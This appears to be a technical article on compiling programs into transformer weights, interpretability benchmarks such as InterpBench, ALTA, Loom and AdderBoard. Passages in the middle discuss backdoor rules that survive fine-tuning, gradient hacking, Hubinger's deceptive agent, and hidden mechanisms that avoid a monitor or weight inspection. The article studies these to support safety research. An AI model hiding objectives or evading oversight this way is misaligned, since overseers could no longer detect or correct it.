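InterpBench has 86 networks by its developers' count. Tracr supplied the target circuits for 85 of them, 26 from programs written by GPT-4 and 59 from an existing collection called TracrBench. The tasks include reversing a sequence, labelling words as rare or common, and taking the square root of each number. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with Tracr's usual one or two, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Each network took roughly one to eight hours to train on one graphics processor.

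The last network does a simplified version of indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Its circuit has three steps: find the repeated name, pass that information on, and raise the scores of all the other names. Researchers had earlier traced a 26-head circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and many tests of interpretability tools treat it as the right answer. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 outside the published circuit affect the output more than some parts inside it. One MLP the original study did not examine changes the answer in 99.9% of swaps. A benchmark based on the published circuit could therefore lower a tool's score for correctly identifying parts that the circuit leaves out.

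Gupta and colleagues measured success in two ways. Interchange accuracy is how often the network matches the program after a swap inside the circuit, and strict accuracy is how often a swap outside the circuit leaves the answer unchanged. The 16 networks in their main evaluation scored 100% on both. The 69 they added later scored between 99.6% and 100%.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the output of one part outside the circuit with its average, which changed almost nothing, and with zero, which broke some networks. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside part changed 75% of the answers. Strict training allows this because it only requires outside parts to have no *varying* effect. If a part always outputs 5, swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it removes a constant that later layers may need.

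Averaging all the parts outside the circuit at once also lowered accuracy, to 63% in a network that only has to return its input unchanged. Training swapped only one outside part at a time in the 16 main networks, so backup parts may explain the drop. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that so many changes at once can push any network into states it never reaches in normal use. In either case, a score of 100% applies only to the kind of swap used in training.

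### What keeps the circuit in place

InterpBench shows that gradient descent can produce a designed circuit and maintain it while the loss rewards it. This is not evidence that designed circuits survive ordinary training, because the InterpBench loss compares the network with the correct circuit at every step, whereas ordinary training uses only the behaviour term. The networks are also new transformers, not copies of the compiled weights, so the result is closer to showing that a circuit can be learned with a great deal of help than to showing that it persists. A test of persistence would take a finished network, remove the two intervention terms from the loss, and continue training.

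The closest thing to such a test is the comparison with networks trained without the strictness term. These networks still carried the program's variables in the assigned parts, because the interchange term required it. But parts outside the circuit also had large effects on the output, because nothing in the loss penalized this.

A finished InterpBench network might well keep its circuit for a while if trained on the behaviour term alone, because its loss is already close to zero and Gupta and colleagues found that its gradients were very small. But the circuit would persist only because the gradients were too small to change it, and nothing would restore it if noise or a new task disturbed it.

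In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs, but had to discard 21 of the resulting networks because they did not reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile. Different settings might have worked for some of the discarded networks, since Gupta and colleagues had found that results on some tasks varied a lot with the random seed and the weight on the strictness term.

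The loss also doesn't constrain how a part encodes its variable. In the compressed sorting network, the list position apparently changed from a one-hot code to a number. That change would pass an interchange test as long as later layers could read the new code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* deliberately uses this freedom. It starts with six hard-coded transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and makes 100 variants of each with the InterpBench technique. The variants have different weights and architectures but keep the same algorithm, and their activations still reflected it. On a scale where 1 means that the activations don't distinguish two groups of networks, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting algorithm and a counting-based one averaged only 0.01.

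In InterpBench, the training code rewards the network for keeping the specified circuit, using a copy of that circuit. To protect its own circuit by gradient hacking, a network would have to produce a similar training pressure itself, through its effect on an ordinary loss.

### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared each kind of network with ones that they had trained normally on the same tasks.

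| Type of network | Difference in weights from ordinary training | Correlation with ordinary training when parts are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange training only | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The first column of numbers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between histograms of the weights, which is zero when two histograms are identical. It covers a single task, computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". By this measure the trained networks are far more realistic than the compiled one. But a histogram doesn't record where each weight is in the network, so shuffling the weights at random would not change the score.

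The other column is based on activations. Gupta and colleagues ran a circuit-discovery tool on each network, replaced the activations of the parts it rejected with their averages, and recorded how accuracy fell as the tool rejected more parts. InterpBench networks matched ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks did, and networks trained without the strictness term matched them slightly better than InterpBench networks did. Gupta and colleagues think this last difference is too small to support any substantial claim, but it would make sense for the strictness term to reduce realism somewhat, because ordinary training does not specifically suppress unused parts.

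The networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability tools, describes the InterpBench tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits. Many of the networks also share the same circuit. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 84 networks based on Tracr programs as duplicates of eight others, and one more as defective. (The released set also has two networks for indirect objects. The InterpBench paper lists one task twice, which probably explains why it counts 85 Tracr networks.) There are so many duplicates because many tasks apply one function to each number, and a single MLP can double a number, square it or take its sine. An average over the whole benchmark is therefore mostly an average over a few circuits.

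### Finding the circuit

A circuit-discovery method scores every connection in a network by how much it matters. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

Raw compiled networks are too easy a test to rank these methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score of 1.0 on four Tracr tasks with a quite different method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three methods on two Tracr networks, and all three were perfect once they removed connections the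 same way the true circuit's definition did. This condition matters because zeroing and swapping pick out different circuits even in a compiled network. For example, a part with a constant output belongs to the zeroing circuit but not the swapping one.

InterpBench does show differences between the methods. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did significantly better than three of the four other methods, including subnetwork probing, which had looked about as good as ACDC in earlier tests. Plain EAP came last. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, although 16 networks are too few to show that the two are equally good.

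Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on another set of 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The last column below shows how much of the true circuit each method found when it could keep no more connections than the circuit has.

| Method | How it scores connections | Median AUROC | Median share of circuit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Cuts them one at a time, starting from the output | 0.979 | 56% |
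| EAP-IG | Estimates the effect of cuts from gradients averaged over several points | 0.975 | 58% |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of cuts from a single gradient | 0.960 | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns which connections the network can do without | 0.855 | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, by part | Learns which heads and MLPs the network can do without | 0.848 | 36% |

EAP is no longer last. The order also depends on how the methods are scored. The AUROC figures in the table use every possible cut-off, but Tan and colleagues' main analysis uses ten fixed circuit sizes. In that analysis, EAP-IG comes first and ACDC falls behind two new methods of their own. EAP-IG is at or near the top in every version, but the rest of the ranking doesn't support strong conclusions.

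The last column is less encouraging than the AUROC scores. The typical true circuit contains only 5.7% of a network's connections, so a method can rank most connections correctly and still miss four in ten of those in the circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness on 16 InterpBench networks, where missed connections made up 72% to 81% of three methods' errors. Someone looking for a hidden mechanism can check a false alarm but gets no sign of a missed connection, which makes missed connections the worse kind of error.

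Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents the correct circuits from 84 InterpBench networks, let them run experiments on the networks, and asked them what each part did. The best agent chose the right label out of five for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best score for describing a part's role in words was only 0.59 out of 1, although one agent correctly described the overall task in 83% of cases. The stronger agents' first guesses usually fitted what they had observed. They more often went wrong when testing those guesses, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed to run. The four models in the study are no longer the strongest available, so these scores probably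 understate what agents can do now.

### From weights back to a program

A more ambitious test is to recover the source code itself. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tried this in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. The decompiler takes each weight matrix as one token and outputs the program piece by piece.

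On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the source exactly 26% of the time. Functional equivalence is arguably a fairer measure, because different programs can do the same thing, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. In one case, it wrote "the absolute value of x" where the source had "x if positive, otherwise 0". The two were equivalent there because x was never negative.

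Thurnherr and Riesen do not expect the current decompiler to work on ordinary networks. Its training data had sparse, orderly weights, and it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. They suggest a narrower tool for detecting particular features, such as deceptive tendencies or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates). A compiler could supply the thousands of labelled examples needed to train such a tool, but those examples would have equally unrealistic weights.

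Huang and colleagues' translate-and-prune method had more success with ordinarily trained networks. For one four-layer network that finds the most common symbol, pruning cut the program from more than 16 million lines to three. Among networks that could handle longer inputs, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and for nine of the 14 formal languages.

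## ALTA and Loom: algorithms a transformer can hold but may not learn

Many trained transformers can't handle inputs longer than those they saw in training. The architecture may be unable to represent a method that works at every length, or it may be able to, but training produced something else. The failure alone doesn't show which. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that helps distinguish the two cases. If a compiled network handles long inputs and a trained network of similar design doesn't, the problem is learnability.

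### Loops from one repeated layer

Tracr gives each step of a program its own layer, so the number of steps can't depend on the input. ALTA gives every layer the same weights, so running ten layers is like running one block of code ten times. A program can also name a variable that marks a position as finished, and the network stops once every position has finished.

ALTA also stores its MLPs more compactly. Tracr's lookup tables need an entry for every combination of values, whereas ALTA uses a list of rules with one hidden unit per rule. Checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words would take 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries in a full table, but only 1,000 rules in ALTA.

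The parity program uses both features. The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each position has a `parity` bit, which starts as the input bit, and a `done` bit, which starts at 1 for the first position and 0 for the rest. In every layer, two attention heads fetch both bits from the position on the left. The MLP then updates a position only if that position is not done and its left neighbour is. The update sets `parity` to 1 if the two parity bits differ and 0 if they match, and sets `done` to 1.

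On the string 1, 0, 1, the answer moves one position to the right with each layer:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position ends with 0, which is correct because the string has two 1s. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

The final update, at position 2, uses a rule with four conditions: this position is not done, its neighbour is done, and both parity bits are 1. One hidden unit adds up the four matching one-hot entries, subtracts 3, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so it outputs 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing weights add 1 to the "parity is 0" dimension and subtract 1 from the "parity is 1" dimension, which flips the bit. Of the program's seven rules, two change `parity`, one changes `done`,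 and four clear the fetched bits so that the heads can write new ones in the next layer.

### What ordinary training finds instead

Shaw and colleagues wrote three parity programs. Two of them pass the answer along as above. One of these finds the left neighbour by looking up its position number, and the other always looks one place to the left. The third counts all the 1s with a single attention head and then looks up whether that count is odd. It needs only one layer, but a separate rule for every possible count.

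They then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The eight versions had 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and absolute or relative positions. Forty layers with shared weights are enough to run the step-by-step method on every test string. All eight networks scored 100% on strings of up to 20 bits, but between 49% and 65% on longer ones, where guessing would give 50%.

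The networks seem to have learned to count. Those with relative positions did better than chance on long strings, but only because some long strings contain no more ones than the training strings did. Once a string had slightly more than 20 ones, these networks gave the same answer whatever the count, so their accuracy alternated between 0% and 100% as the count changed between odd and even.

Shaw and colleagues also tried supervising the intermediate steps. They ran each program on the training strings and recorded its variables before and after every MLP step. They then trained an MLP to reproduce those steps and inserted it into a network whose other weights came from the compiler.

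| How the network got its weights | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from any of the three programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on steps, always looking one place left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on steps, looking up position numbers | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Trained on steps, counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Ordinary training, eight versions | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

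With intermediate supervision, the model learned one of the programs perfectly from the same short strings. The compiler supplied the attention heads, so training only had to find the MLP. Even with this much help, the model did not learn the other two programs perfectly.

### Parts the training data never use

Shaw and colleagues explain these failures with the idea of a minimal program. A program is minimal for a training set if removing any part of it would change at least one prediction on that set. The program that always looks one place left is minimal because short strings use all seven of its rules, but the counting program is not, because strings of up to 20 bits never use its rules for counts of 21 or more. The program that looks up position numbers also has unused rules, for positions beyond the training length. When Shaw and colleagues deleted the unused parts and compiled what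 was left, the resulting programs failed on the same kinds of input as the networks trained on the steps.

The ALTA paper also proves a result about which compiled rules survive further training. Suppose the loss is the total error in reproducing the program's steps plus a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If a rule never fires in training, its hidden unit always outputs 0, so its outgoing weights get no gradient from the error and the penalty shrinks them. If a rule does fire, changing one of its outgoing weights by ε raises the error by at least |ε| and lowers the penalty by at most α|ε|, so the weight stays where it is when α is below 1. In a compiled MLP with a minimal set of rules, any small change to any single weight raises the loss.

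The theorem also covers rules with an unnecessary condition, meaning one that holds in training whenever the rule's other conditions do. The proof assumes that the weight on this condition has no effect on the error, which seems to be a mistake. For a rule with two conditions, the hidden unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both hold. Lowering either weight to 0.9 reduces the output to 0.9 and raises the error, even if that condition is always true. To drop the condition without raising the error, training would have to lower its weight and raise the unit's constant term together. The argument about rules that never fire still holds.

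The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary training on final answers, where a model can still fail to learn a program even when the training data use every part of it. SCAN tests how well networks recombine what they have learned by having them translate commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences such as JUMP JUMP. ALTA's program solves every example by building a parse tree and reading the actions from it. It needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units but up to 512 layers. A minimal version, with only the parts used on the training data, also solves all the hardest test sets, so the training data cover everything the program needs.

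Ordinary transformers fitted the SCAN training data with as few as two layers, but scored only 1% to 13% on those test sets. Extra layers did not help. In one series, accuracy on longer sequences fell from 11% with two encoder layers to 5% with 256. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favours methods that need few layers. The number of rules doesn't explain the parity results, since the minimal counting program has 31 rules and the step-by-step one has seven.

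### An idle mechanism in a hand-built network

Suppose a designer adds a harmful rule that fires only on a trigger, and someone then fine-tunes the network on data without the trigger. The data don't change the rule's weights, but a weight penalty shrinks them. With a penalty of 0.01w² and plain gradient descent at a step size of 0.001, the weights shrink by 0.002% per step. They are still at 98% of their starting values after 1,000 steps, and halving them takes about 35,000 steps. By then the rule has a quarter of its original effect, because both the hidden unit's output and its outgoing weights have halved. If the penalty excludes the constant term, a rule with four conditions stops firing sooner, when its weights reach three quarters of their starting value (4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0).

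An idle mechanism can therefore survive a short fine-tuning run even if it does nothing to preserve itself, though changes elsewhere in the network could break it. If training changed how a variable was encoded, as it apparently did in the compressed Tracr sorter, an idle rule that still read the old encoding would stop working, and no training signal would repair it. Training from a random start is unlikely to build an elaborate rule that the training data never activate, since the loss doesn't reward it.

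This reasoning fits a backdoor better than it fits the deception that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Their deceptive agent goes to corner A during training because it has worked out that this will let it reach corner B more often later. If that calculation chooses the agent's moves in training, removing it would change those moves. A separate rule such as "after training, go to B" would be idle during training. Whether training is likely to erode a hidden objective therefore depends on whether the network also uses that objective to behave well.

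### Whole computers in the weights

ALTA compiles each program into its own set of weights. An older approach puts a general-purpose computer into the weights and supplies the program as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach and compares the input to a punchcard that holds both instructions and data. The network runs in a loop, taking its previous output as its next input. One version supports only one type of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a chosen instruction if the result is zero or less. With unlimited memory, SUBLEQ is enough for any computation.

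*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended this to 22 instructions in 8 layers. By Turkcan's count, Giannou and colleagues needed 10 layers for SUBLEQ alone. Loom's default configuration has 4.7 million parameters, all derived by formula, and 99.9% of them are zero. Its state is a table of 1,024 columns with 155 numbers in each. The program's instructions take up 928 columns, its data 64, and working space the remaining 32.

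Each pass through the network executes one instruction:

1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction that the program counter points to.
2. Layers 2 and 3 fetch the numbers it needs, following pointers if necessary.
3. Layer 4 subtracts one number from another.
4. Layer 5 writes the result to memory.
5. Layers 6 and 7 choose the next instruction.
6. Layer 8 snaps the stored bits back to exactly −1 or +1, so that small errors don't build up.

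Loom needs only one arithmetic layer because it turns every instruction into a subtraction. To add c to b, it prepares −c and computes b − (−c). To copy c, it computes c − 0.

Turkcan also wrote a compiler that translates a subset of the C programming language into Loom's instructions. Loom passed all 111 tests, and the demonstrations include a Sudoku solver, the game Snake, and a simple 3D shooting game. But Loom is slow. The shooting game needs about 500 passes to advance one tick, which takes around five seconds at about 10 milliseconds per pass on a desktop graphics card.

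Loom runs Snake and the shooting game on identical weights. The program is in the input, so someone who understood the weights completely still couldn't tell from them which game Loom was about to play. Anyone checking Loom for a harmful program would therefore have to inspect the state as well as the weights.

Sah put a calculator inside an existing language model, and others have done the same with computers. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that compile processors and a file system into Alibaba's Qwen models. It also compiles a small trained network into a larger one.

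Language models can now write some weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks without any training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the game Breakout, where Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. These are plain networks with two hidden layers, not transformers, and they behave like compiled programs. Two language models translated one of them into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

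Astra did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program to compile. Goworek and colleagues report that its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of every digit and 97% for a trained network of the same shape. This is the reverse of the parity result, because training easily finds a good solution that the architecture can hold but Astra could not write. Failing to build a mechanism by hand is therefore poor evidence that training couldn't produce it.

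### The argument from universality

If a looped transformer can run almost any program, it can run a harmful one, so a general construction is enough to show that this is possible. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with code that turns a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a transformer that simulates it up to a chosen length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2026) collects recipes for encoding algorithms in transformer weights. Anyone who can write a toy deceptive agent as a short program can therefore be fairly confident that suitable weights exist before working them out.

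Hand-written weights are weak evidence about trained models. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A researcher could build the toy deceiver whether or not training ever produces deception. Building it would show that a transformer can represent the deceptive algorithm, but should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether training would produce one. Similarly, Loom can play Snake, but that is little reason to think ordinary language models contain a copy of the game.

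Universality also applies only to behaviour that someone can specify as a program. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, notes that compilers to neural network weights still handle only small programs and a limited range of operations. A deceptive language model would probably need to recognise from context whether it was in training, which may be more like recognising digits than computing parity.

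The best defense of explicit constructions is that they put a limit on the resources a mechanism needs, which general proofs of universality often leave vague. Universal computation needs enough memory and either a loop or room to write out intermediate steps. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. Sah notes that a single pass through such a model, at limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. Loops of unlimited length require the model to write out intermediate steps. A hidden mechanism that depends on a long search must therefore either fit within the available layers or do some of its work in the text, where a monitor might notice it.

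If every Loom instruction needed its own eight layers, a 96-layer model could execute 12 instructions per token, while one tick of the shooting game would take 4,000 layers. That many layers would be enough, but a different design might need far fewer. ALTA's version of SUBLEQ takes three layers per instruction, but the number of hidden units it needs grows with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold, which is about 17 million for 256 values. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives each line of a program its own group of attention heads and runs all the groups in parallel, so a longer program makes that part of the network wider rather than deeper.

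The number of layers a mechanism needs may also affect whether training finds it. In both the parity and SCAN experiments, the trained networks apparently learned methods that needed few layers, even though those methods failed on the test sets. This evidence comes from small networks on two tasks, but it suggests that a harmful mechanism needing two layers is a more realistic worry than one needing 500. If a network can get the same training loss from a shallower mechanism with no hidden objective, a working example of a deeper, deceptive one gives little reason to expect that training would produce it.

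## AdderBoard: ten-digit addition with hand-set and trained weights

The parity and SCAN experiments showed that training can fail to find a method even when the architecture can implement it. AdderBoard, an online contest that began in early 2026, measures how small a transformer can be and still add two ten-digit numbers, both when a person chooses its weights and when training has to find them.

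The contest grew out of a comparison between two AI coding agents. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, had asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train the smallest transformer they could that got at least 99% of sums right. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other people, many of them working with AI agents, soon made much smaller ones.

### The rules and the records

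An entry must contain at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, feeding each digit back in as input. The code around the network has to be generic enough to work with weights for a different task. Otherwise an entrant could keep track of the carry in Python instead of in the network. A script tests each entry on 10 edge cases, including the longest chains of carries, and on 10,000 random pairs.

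Papailiopoulos keeps one table for hand-set weights and another for trained ones. The trained table accepts any general-purpose learning algorithm, including evolutionary search, so its entries need not come from gradient descent. In both tables, a value shared by several parts of the network counts as one parameter. The parameter count includes learned position vectors but not fixed ones, such as sine waves.

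In April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62, and both scored 100%. The hand-set entry has a two-dimensional residual stream, one attention head and two hidden units. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that also passes all 10,010 tests, although the April table still listed its 67-parameter predecessor.

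The hand-set record has since dropped to five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research system in which an agent designed the five-parameter adder in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. The adder has one attention layer with two heads, and it passed all the tests on three random seeds. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is allowed.

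### Litzenberger's running sum

In late February the smallest hand-set entry had 36 parameters. Litzenberger (2026) designed it and explains how it works in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network has two layers and a five-dimensional residual stream. One dimension holds the value of the current digit, and the others mark the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign. The network reads and writes numbers with the most significant digit first and pads them with zeros, as in 7650676663+0149460439=07800137102.

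People usually add column by column. Litzenberger's network instead holds the entire sum as one number in one activation:

1. A head in the first layer works out the place value of the current digit from its distance to the last marker. It uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. With a slope of ln 10, every extra token of distance divides the attention weight by ten, so the weights run 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, and start again at the next marker.
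2. The first layer's MLP has a gate that lets it multiply two numbers, and it multiplies each digit by its place value. Digits after the equals sign get a negative value.
3. The head in the second layer attends equally to everything so far. This gives the average of the scaled digits, which is the total divided by the number of tokens. The network scales the candidate answers by the same factor, so the division cancels out.
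4. The last MLP compares the total with each of the ten possible next digits and gives the highest score to the closest.

For 58 + 67, the total after the equals sign is 125. In the hundreds place, the candidates 0, 1 and 2 are at 50, 150 and 250, half a step above their face value. 125 is closest to 150, so the network writes 1. That digit enters the total as −100, which leaves 25. The candidates for the tens place are at 5, 15, 25 and so on, so the network writes 2 and the total drops to 5. In the units place, 5 is exactly halfway between 4.5 (for the digit 4) and 5.5 (for the digit 5), so Litzenberger had to make the last digit round up.

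No part of this network computes a carry. The extra ten from 8 + 7 is already inside the 125.

Ordinary softmax would not work for the first step, because a marker that scored far above every other token would get a weight near 1 at any distance. Litzenberger uses a variant that adds 1 to softmax's denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. A bias of −30 lowers every score so far that the added 1 makes up almost all of the denominator. The weights are then about 10⁻¹³ or less, and they fall by a factor of ten per token, to within about one part in 10¹³.

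The network needs that accuracy because a sum can have eleven digits. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven digits, and near ten billion they are spaced 1,024 apart. The network therefore runs in double precision, which uses 64 bits.

### Why Litzenberger doubts that training could find it

Litzenberger gives three reasons: the very large output scores would probably make training unstable, the ALiBi head would be hard to learn, and almost nobody trains in double precision. In the Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, ks2048 (2026) asked whether anyone had trained the 36-parameter design from random weights. Litzenberger replied with the point about precision and did not mention any such run.

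The precision argument explains why nobody would find this design by accident in normal practice, but it gives little reason to think that training couldn't reach it. Double precision is slow and expensive for a large language model, but a network with 36 parameters would train quickly in it on an ordinary computer.

The argument about output scores is better. In this design, the candidates are one place value apart, so the differences between their scores shrink tenfold with every digit the network writes. Scores large enough to separate the candidates clearly in the units place are about ten billion times larger than necessary at the start of the answer. The contest only checks which digit scores highest, but a training loss would also depend on the size of the scores, and one confident mistake in an early digit would produce an enormous penalty.

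Near-ties also cause trouble. If the remaining total is 199, the digit 1 is 49 away and the digit 2 is 51 away. The network correctly picks 1, but by a narrow margin, like the hand-coded gridworld player's best action. The tiny attention weights also shrink the gradients, as in saturated heads, while the large output scores amplify them. Gradient descent would need a single step size that suited all of these conditions.

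Litzenberger thinks that training could probably learn something analogous. These are objections to one way of adding, and trained networks do add.

### A trained network with 57 parameters

Zarechnev's network has one layer, one attention head and a five-dimensional residual stream. Two dimensions describe the digit and three describe its position. The network reads and writes the units digit first, which makes carrying easier because the carry into each column comes from a column it has already finished.

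The digits 0 to 9 lie evenly spaced on an arc of a circle. Three trained numbers fix the whole arrangement: the radius A, the starting angle s and the step δ between neighbouring digits. Digit d sits at

(A cos(s + dδ), A sin(s + dδ)).

After training, the radius was 11.07 and the step about 7.7°, so the ten digits covered 69.3° in all.

An arc suits addition because when an attention head averages the points for two digits, the direction of the result depends only on the digits' sum. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the previous version, shows the head giving about half its attention to each of two digits, x and y. By a trigonometric identity, the average is a vector at the angle s + (x + y)δ/2, with length A cos((x − y)δ/2). The vectors for 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 point the same way and differ in length by about 1%, and the vector for 0 + 8 is only 14% shorter than the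 one for 4 + 4.

The MLP's two hidden units push in opposite directions and together detect whether the column's total has reached ten. With one hidden unit, the network got only 60% of digits right.

The head finds the right digits using only their positions. Queries and keys share one matrix, which saves parameters but would make attention symmetric, with position 3 attending to position 4 exactly as much as 4 attends to 3. One more trained number breaks this symmetry by rotating the queries by 28°. A single 2-by-5 matrix serves as the head's value matrix, the second layer of the MLP and part of the output step.

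The write-up gives two accounts of how carries pass between columns. The more plausible one, given at the end, is that the 57-parameter version works them out using the digits it has already written. If a column carried, the sum of its two input digits exceeds the digit written below them by 9 or 10. Otherwise the difference is 0 or −1, so a simple threshold can tell the two cases apart. According to the introduction, a one-layer network must work out carries from the input digits alone because it hasn't written its earlier answers yet. But this network writes the units digit first, so the earlier answers are available. Looking at one neighbouring column of the input wouldn't be enough either. In 9999999999 + 1, for example, the digits in the tens column add up to only 9, and the column carries because the units column did.

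### A curriculum full of carries

Long chains of carries are the hardest part to learn, because random examples rarely contain them. An incoming carry changes whether a column carries only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so each extra column makes a chain ten times rarer.

Zarechnev therefore filled 80% of the early training examples with carries and reduced that share steadily to zero. An earlier schedule had used 30% and removed the extra carries once accuracy passed a threshold. At higher shares, that rule caused a cycle in which accuracy rose, the schedule removed the extra carries, accuracy fell, and the schedule restored them.

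About one random seed in ten produced a working 75-parameter network with the earlier schedule, while all three seeds tried with the new one produced a working 74-parameter network. The improvement is almost certainly real, since three successes in a row would happen one time in a thousand at the old rate. But calling it a rise from 10% to 100%, as the write-up does, is too strong, because a true rate of 50% would still give three out of three one time in eight. evindor's *MicroAdder* repository (Zarechnev's code) lists one successful seed for the 57-parameter network, and neither the repository nor the write-up gives a success rate.

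The successful run took 60,000 steps, or about five minutes on one graphics processor. For most of that time, the network got many individual digits right but hardly any whole sums. Around step 44,000, it suddenly began to get whole sums right, a pattern known as grokking.

### The two designs side by side

| | Litzenberger, hand-set | Zarechnev, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Order of digits | Most significant first | Units first |
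| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| A digit is stored as | Its value, in one dimension | A point on an arc, in two dimensions |
| Attention | Weights digits by powers of ten, then averages all of them | Picks out particular digits by position |
| Carries | Never computed separately | Detected by two hidden units |
| Finest distinction needed | One unit in a sum of up to 20 billion | One unit in a column total of up to 19 |
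| Choice of output digit | Smallest distance from the total | Best match with the digits' points on the arc |

The sixth row accounts for much of the rest of the table. Litzenberger's design needs few parts because it encodes everything in one extremely precise number. The trained network treats each column as a small problem that rough arithmetic can solve, and repeats the procedure eleven times. Training adds noise to weights and penalises large ones, so the trained network unsurprisingly uses the method that tolerates imprecision.

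Two networks are too few to show that designers generally choose one method and training generally produces another, though. Ganesan's five-parameter adder is hand-set, but it has a smooth gate for the carry and passes carries along through the digits it has written, so it resembles the trained network more than it resembles Litzenberger's. People also reused ideas across the two tables. Zarechnev took rotated queries from a 40-parameter hand-set model, and they saved 11 parameters in the trained network.

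People also made many of the trained network's structural choices. Zarechnev and Claude started from someone else's 242-parameter design and reduced it in twelve steps, usually after looking at what training had produced. In one case the digits lay on an ellipse whose two axes differed by 0.5%, so the next version used a circle and saved a parameter. In another, the position vectors had settled near a regular spiral, so the next version fixed them to an exact one. Training found all 57 remaining parameters from random starting values, but people had repeatedly narrowed the search space based on earlier solutions.

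### How big is the gap?

Zarechnev calls the difference between the two records a discoverability gap, meaning the extra parameters needed when the solution has to be found by training rather than known in advance. Zarechnev puts the gap at 1.43 times, comparing a trained model of 57 parameters with a hand-set model of 40. Other pairs of records give very different ratios.

| Records compared | Hand-set | Trained | Ratio |
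|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News discussion, late February 2026 | 36 | 311 | 8.6 |
| Zarechnev, March | 40 | 57 | 1.4 |
| AdderBoard, April | 10 | 62 | 6.2 |
| Ganesan's hand-set adder and Zarechnev's trained one | 5 | 57 | 11.4 |

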